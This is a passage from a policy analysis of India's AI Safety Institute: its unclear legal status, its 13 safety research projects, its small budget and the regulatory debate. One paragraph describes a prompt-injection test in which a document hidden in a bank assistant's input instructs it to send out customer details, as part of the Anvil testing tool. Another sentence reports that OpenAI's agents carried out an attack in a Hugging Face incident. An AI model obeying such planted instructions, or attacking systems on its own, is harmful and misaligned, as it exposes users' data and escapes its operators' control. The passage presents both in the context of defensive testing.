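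The programme, CeRAI's *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI*, is more tentative, proposing to discuss the "need and interest" in such a repository and listing what it would "possibly" contain. The planned panel on the commons had speakers from the Frontier Model Forum, Infosys, the British institute, Microsoft Research and two Indian institutes of technology. The programme names nobody from an institution in any other developing country. People from such institutions may have attended the closed discussions, for which it gives no names, but the speakers in the public sessions were mostly Indian experts and representatives of institutions from rich countries.

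The declaration from the AI Impact Summit (2026) contains two paragraphs on the subject. In the first, the signatories recognise the importance of security, voluntary measures led by industry, technical solutions and "appropriate policy frameworks". In the second, they recognise a "Trusted AI Commons", a voluntary platform for tools, benchmarks and best practices. This is probably the Chennai proposal under a new name. The platform is now for "all" rather than specifically for the Global South, and the declaration does not specify who will run or fund it.

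The summit's theme was "Safe and Trusted AI", but the heading in the declaration is "Secure and Trusted AI", and the words "safe" and "safety" do not appear in the text. The change resembles Britain's renaming of its institute a year earlier. The new wording may have made the declaration easier for the United States to accept, although the text gives no reason for the change.

The New Delhi Declaration does not mention the IndiaAI Safety Institute or the existing network of safety institutes, though it does mention a new network of institutions that use AI for science. Companies signed two separate commitments in New Delhi, and these too were voluntary, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

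India did much better on the number of signatories. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) gives an early count of 86 countries and two international organisations. The list published with the declaration has 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91 countries and organisations. The United States, China and Russia all signed, as did many developing countries, including Brazil, Indonesia, Ethiopia and Kenya. Nigeria, South Africa and Pakistan are not on the published list.

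Getting the United States and China to sign the same text was a diplomatic success. But countries could sign it without changing anything they did, so their signatures are weak evidence that they want India to lead them on safety.

### India and the network of institutes

The international network of safety institutes is a smaller group, but its members test models together. In late 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examines the network's three published joint exercises, which ran from November 2024 to July 2025. Ten members took part: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States, which missed the last exercise.

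India was not among them. Kenya was the only member usually called a developing country. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* propose that the institute represent India in the network, but the study, published in November 2026, found no joint exercise after July 2025 in which the institute could have begun doing so.

Kenya's membership suggests that lack of money or computing power need not keep India out. In the multilingual exercise, Singapore's institute ran the tests in all ten languages and wrote the guide for reviewers. The other participants mainly helped with translation and judged answers, work that Indian universities could do now. But Singapore made many of the important choices about method. India would want a share in those choices if it meant to represent other countries' interests, and it would have to earn that by leading an exercise of its own, most obviously a test in several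 South Asian languages.

### The demand for a seat

India has kept making the political claim since the summit. In July 2026 its junior foreign minister, Kirti Vardhan Singh, told the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva that developing countries had to close "glaring capacity gaps" before they could take a meaningful part in governing AI, according to IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026). He also insisted that the dialogue belonged at the United Nations, where every member state has a place.

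When President Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September, he and Trump agreed to set up a channel for AI safety and incidents and to hold further talks in November. On 7 October Shrivastava objected to the United States and China writing the rules alone. He said that India, "one of the leaders of Global South", and other countries had to be part of the consultation.

The demand is fair, because rules that Washington and Beijing agree on could determine which models Indians can use. But neither government has to grant the consultation Shrivastava was asking for. India would have a better chance of being consulted if it offered something the two powers lacked, such as reliable results on how their companies' models behave in Hindi, Tamil and Bengali.

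## How much of the institute exists in December 2026?

The latest known official comment on the institute's status dates from 7 October 2026, and it implies that the government had not yet formally set the institute up. Seventeen months earlier, IndiaAI had written that the institute already existed. The public descriptions, in order of date, do not fit together:

- In the January 2025 announcement, which the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser reproduces, the government wrote that the institute "will be set up".
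- On 9 May 2025, in its call for partners, IndiaAI wrote that the institute "has been established".
- In a written reply reported by Lokmat Times, the government stated that India "has established" the institute. LatestLY covers what is probably the same reply, which Vaishnaw gave to the lower house of parliament on 30 July 2025.
- On 15 February 2026, in an explainer on the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, officials named the institute among the "new national institutions" that the guidelines recommend creating.
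- Two days later, Prime Minister Modi told the news agency ANI that India had "created a dedicated mechanism" when it launched the institute in January 2025, as Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI Safety Institute is dedicated mechanism for ethical, safe, and responsible deployment* (2026) reports.
- In the second half of March 2026, the government magazine New India Samachar described the institute as "working to build AI safety, security, and trust".
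- On 7 October 2026 Sudeep Shrivastava, the IndiaAI Mission's chief operating officer, said that the mission would add more safety projects after the institute's "formal constitution". That phrase is a paraphrase by Business Standard, so he may have used other words.

The February explainer is itself inconsistent about whether the institute exists. It recommends that the government "establish" the AI Governance Group and "constitute" the expert committee, but give the institute "adequate resources", which suggests it already exists. Yet the explainer's list of existing institutions for AI governance includes only MeitY and NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank.

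### A programme without a legal form?

The most likely explanation is that the institute has so far been a programme within IndiaAI rather than a separate organisation, though no official seems to have said so. A ministry can start a programme by giving some of its officials a task and a name, then issue a call for partners in that name and reasonably say it has established something. A separate organisation needs a founding order or legal registration, and usually a governing board and a head. "Formal constitution" would describe that later step. The word "incubated" in the original announcement also fits this reading.

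Officials may also have treated the announcement as the founding. Modi dated the institute's launch to January 2025, when the only known event was Vaishnaw's announcement. If "established" meant only "announced", the institute may never have had a team.

The March magazine is weaker evidence of a working institute than it looks. Its writers reported that eight projects were underway and that the government was still evaluating others, including some on deepfake detection, but the ministry had announced three deepfake projects five months earlier. The writers probably reused an older text, so their sentence about the institute may be just as old.

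It is unclear how much of the institute exists. There seems to be no public record of an order constituting it, a named director, a staff list, partners chosen through the 2025 call, or an evaluation of an AI model published in the institute's name. IndiaAI's page for the call still named no partners in May 2026, ten months after the extended deadline.

This is only weak evidence that the institute has no staff or partners, because a ministry can hire people and sign agreements without telling the press. The lack of published evaluations matters more, because even if the institute tests models in private, companies and regulators cannot act on results they have not seen.

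### The 13 projects

The Safe and Trusted AI pillar is further along. By October 2026, it had 13 research projects, eight from a first call for proposals and five from a second. None of them originated with the institute. The government described the first group to the Rajya Sabha in December 2024, and IndiaAI opened the second call on 10 December that year, seven weeks before Vaishnaw announced the institute.

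The first eight projects cover machine unlearning, synthetic data, bias, ethical frameworks, privacy, explainable AI, governance testing and tools for auditing algorithms. IndiaAI received more than 400 proposals for the second call and chose five, according to the Ministry of Electronics & IT's *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-Edge Solutions for Deepfake Detection* (2025). The ministry published little more than the projects' titles and the organisations running them, so the explanations below describe the techniques in general rather than each team's method.

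**Machine unlearning** means making a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data, such as a patient's records. The surest way is to delete the data and retrain the model from scratch, but this takes a lot of computing for a large model. It takes less computing to divide the training data into, say, 20 parts and train a separate small model on each, so that deleting a record requires retraining only one of them.

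With large language models, researchers more often adjust the finished model. They make it worse at predicting the unwanted text while trying to keep it good at predicting everything else. In the simplest version, they minimise

L(keep) − λ × L(forget)

where L is the model's prediction error on each set of text and λ controls how hard they push. If λ is too high, the model gets worse at unrelated tasks. If it is too low, an attacker can still extract the data. Even an apparently successful result may not last, because a little further training can bring the forgotten material back. A good test therefore compares the adjusted model with one that really was trained without the data, and then tries to recover what it has supposedly forgotten.

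Three of the five projects in the second group are on **deepfake detection**. IIT Jodhpur and IIT Madras are building Saakshya, a system in which several AI agents share the work and look up relevant information before reaching a conclusion. IIT Mandi is working with the forensic service of the northern state of Himachal Pradesh on a tool to detect fake video, fake audio and forged signatures. IIT Kharagpur's system is meant to detect cloned voices in real time.

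A detector usually learns from many real and fake examples. It tends to pick up the traces left by the programs that made the fakes, so it can miss fakes from a newer program. IIT Mandi's project title includes "domain generalization", the technical term for handling material unlike the training examples.

Another problem is that when fakes are rare, even an accurate detector can flag more genuine videos than fake ones. Suppose a detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 2% of genuine videos, and that one video in 100 is fake. Among 10,000 videos, it will flag 95 fakes and 198 genuine ones, so only about a third of the flagged videos are fake. A forensic service that uses such a tool needs to know this before it goes to court.

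**Gender bias in farming advice** is the subject of a project by Digital Futures Lab, a research group, and Karya, which pays people in rural India to produce language data. They plan to publish a benchmark for others to use. A simple test would be to ask a model the same question twice, once as a man and once as a woman, and compare the advice. If the model suggests a tractor loan to the man and a kitchen garden to the woman, it has probably learned a stereotype. However, some differences are correct, because some government schemes are only for women.

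Language makes this harder to test. Hindi verbs often show whether the speaker is a man or a woman, so the model's input may indicate a farmer's gender even when the farmer doesn't state it.

**Penetration testing** means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The company Globals ITES and IIIT Dharwad, a technical institute in Karnataka, are building Anvil, a tool to do this to language models and other generative AI. A tester might give a bank's AI assistant a document containing a hidden instruction to send a customer's details to an outside address. An automated tool can try thousands of versions of such an attack, count how many succeed, and repeat the test whenever the developer updates the model.

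Anvil is close to the work that other countries' institutes do, but it tests only whether outsiders can misuse a model. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's own agents carried out the attack. Finding such behaviour in advance requires testing what agents do when left to work alone.

The official announcements include no results from any of the 13 projects. Some of the teams may have published papers. If so, a national institute could help by collecting them, checking the findings and telling government departments which tools are ready to use.

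### Twenty crore rupees

The pillar's budget is tiny. MeitY gave the figures to the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, which published them in *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), presented to parliament on 30 March.

| Part of the IndiaAI Mission | Five-year budget (crore rupees) | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing power | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
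| Innovation centre | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Startup finance | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| Training and fellowships | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Applications | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Datasets platform | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Overheads and contingency | 102.69 | 1.0% |
| Safe and Trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |

The mission set aside about 205 million rupees for safety, or 41 million a year, and five times as much for overheads and contingencies. If the 13 projects shared the safety money equally, each would get about 16 million rupees and nothing would be left for an institute.

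The partner scheme would use up the money quickly. In the Lucknow example, the government paid 3 million rupees for one modest test of a chatbot. Twenty such tests a year would cost 60 million rupees, which is more than the pillar's average annual budget, before the hub had paid any staff.

These figures do not show how much the ministry thinks the institute needs. The cabinet approved the mission seven months before MeitY consulted on an institute, so nobody could have budgeted for it then. The ministry may have moved money since, but the table could miss a later change because much of the ministry's evidence in that part of the committee's report seems to date from around the start of 2025.

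The government has provided far larger sums for other AI institutions. According to New India Samachar, it has set up a centre of excellence in AI at IIT Madras, announced in the 2025–26 budget, at a cost of 500 crore rupees. That is about 24 times the safety pillar's five-year allocation. A safety institute would probably need a new cabinet decision or a transfer from one of the mission's bigger pillars to get money on that scale.

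### The calls for a working institute

In September 2026, the incidents involving AI agents started an argument in India about testing. Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) reported on 23 September that the government had established an institute for testing and standards. Eight days later, and nearly two years after the consultation, Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), an opinion piece, was apparently still making the case for creating one. Its photo caption warned that if India waited, it would inherit other countries' answers about what AI safety means for the developing world.

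The people Business Standard interviewed disagreed about regulation. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of AiEnsured, wanted an independent regulator for the most advanced and highest-risk systems, with the power to demand tests, investigate incidents, order fixes and delay an unsafe release. He would leave lower-risk uses under voluntary standards. He specialises in AI testing and so has a professional interest in making tests compulsory, but his proposed regulator could act when a company ignored an advisory institute.

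Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs the company TalentiFi-X, thought a blanket law would burden startups that build on foreign models. He preferred voluntary rules for the models themselves and binding rules for their use in areas such as hiring, credit, insurance and public services. He would reconsider if an Indian laboratory began training frontier models. He also said India's immediate need was the ability to test AI systems independently, not another set of principles.

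Both proposals depend on people who can test AI models. Padmanabhuni's regulator would need them to judge whether a model was safe enough to release, and a bank regulator enforcing Mangalwedhe's rules would need them to check a lender's AI for bias. An institute could provide those people under either proposal, which makes it easier to support than a new law.

Ministry officials were less worried. Unnamed officials told the Press Trust of India on 21 September that they saw no reason to slow down, according to Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026). "We are not at the frontier end of it," one said. India wanted applications and models that would work for its people, and the calls for a pause were aimed at frontier models. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) said that wider adoption and its consequences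 were the more immediate concern for India.

This is a reasonable answer to the question of a pause, but it is not a reason for India to do without an institute. A country that mostly uses foreign models has little control over how developers train them. Testing is one of the few ways it can find out what it is buying, and that testing becomes more important as hospitals and banks come to rely on the models.

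### Who acts in the meantime

Other parts of the government have acted on AI without waiting for the institute. Ministry officials said in September that companies already had to report incidents involving AI agents as cyber incidents, and that they were tightening the deadlines and the rules on what reports must contain. CERT-In, the national agency for responding to cyberattacks, coordinates the response. The Reserve Bank of India announced a committee in December 2024 to draw up a framework for the responsible use of AI in finance.

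The government has gone furthest in regulating deepfakes, a harm that voters and politicians could see for themselves. Binding rules it introduced in February 2026 require online platforms to remove AI-generated content within three hours if a court or a competent authority flags it.

Most of these measures take effect after something has gone wrong. An incident report can help others avoid the same attack, and a takedown order can limit the spread of a fake video. A state government could not use either to find out whether a chatbot was safe before offering it to millions of farmers. The institute was supposed to do that kind of assessment. The 13 projects can supply tools for it but have no authority to choose which systems to test.

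### The delayed consultation paper

By summer 2026, the ministry had changed its mind about the need for an AI law. Krishnan, its top civil servant, had defended existing law in late 2024, but on 3 July 2026 he said that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation", according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). He would not predict when a law might appear.

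On 8 October, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month and called safety "the most important point", according to Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). He also said he would ask his department to produce the paper, which suggests that officials had not got far with it. He still wanted a "techno-legal solution" and expected industry to take the main responsibility for dealing with the risks.

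Parliament could pass a law giving the institute a legal form, a budget and the right to demand access to models, or it could give those powers to a separate regulator and leave the institute to advise that regulator. If the ministry is considering these options, it would make some sense to wait until it has decided before formally constituting the institute. But no official is known to have given this as the reason for the delay, and a research team could start testing public models without a statute.

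The paper did not appear on time. On 24 October the Malayalam newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) reported that Vaishnaw had said consultations would begin in the coming weeks. By 6 December the ministry was attributing the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026), which also described worldwide concern about AI and encryption. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI had announced in a joint statement that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. That announcement is a good reason to revisit a draft, but it came four weeks after Vaishnaw's deadline.
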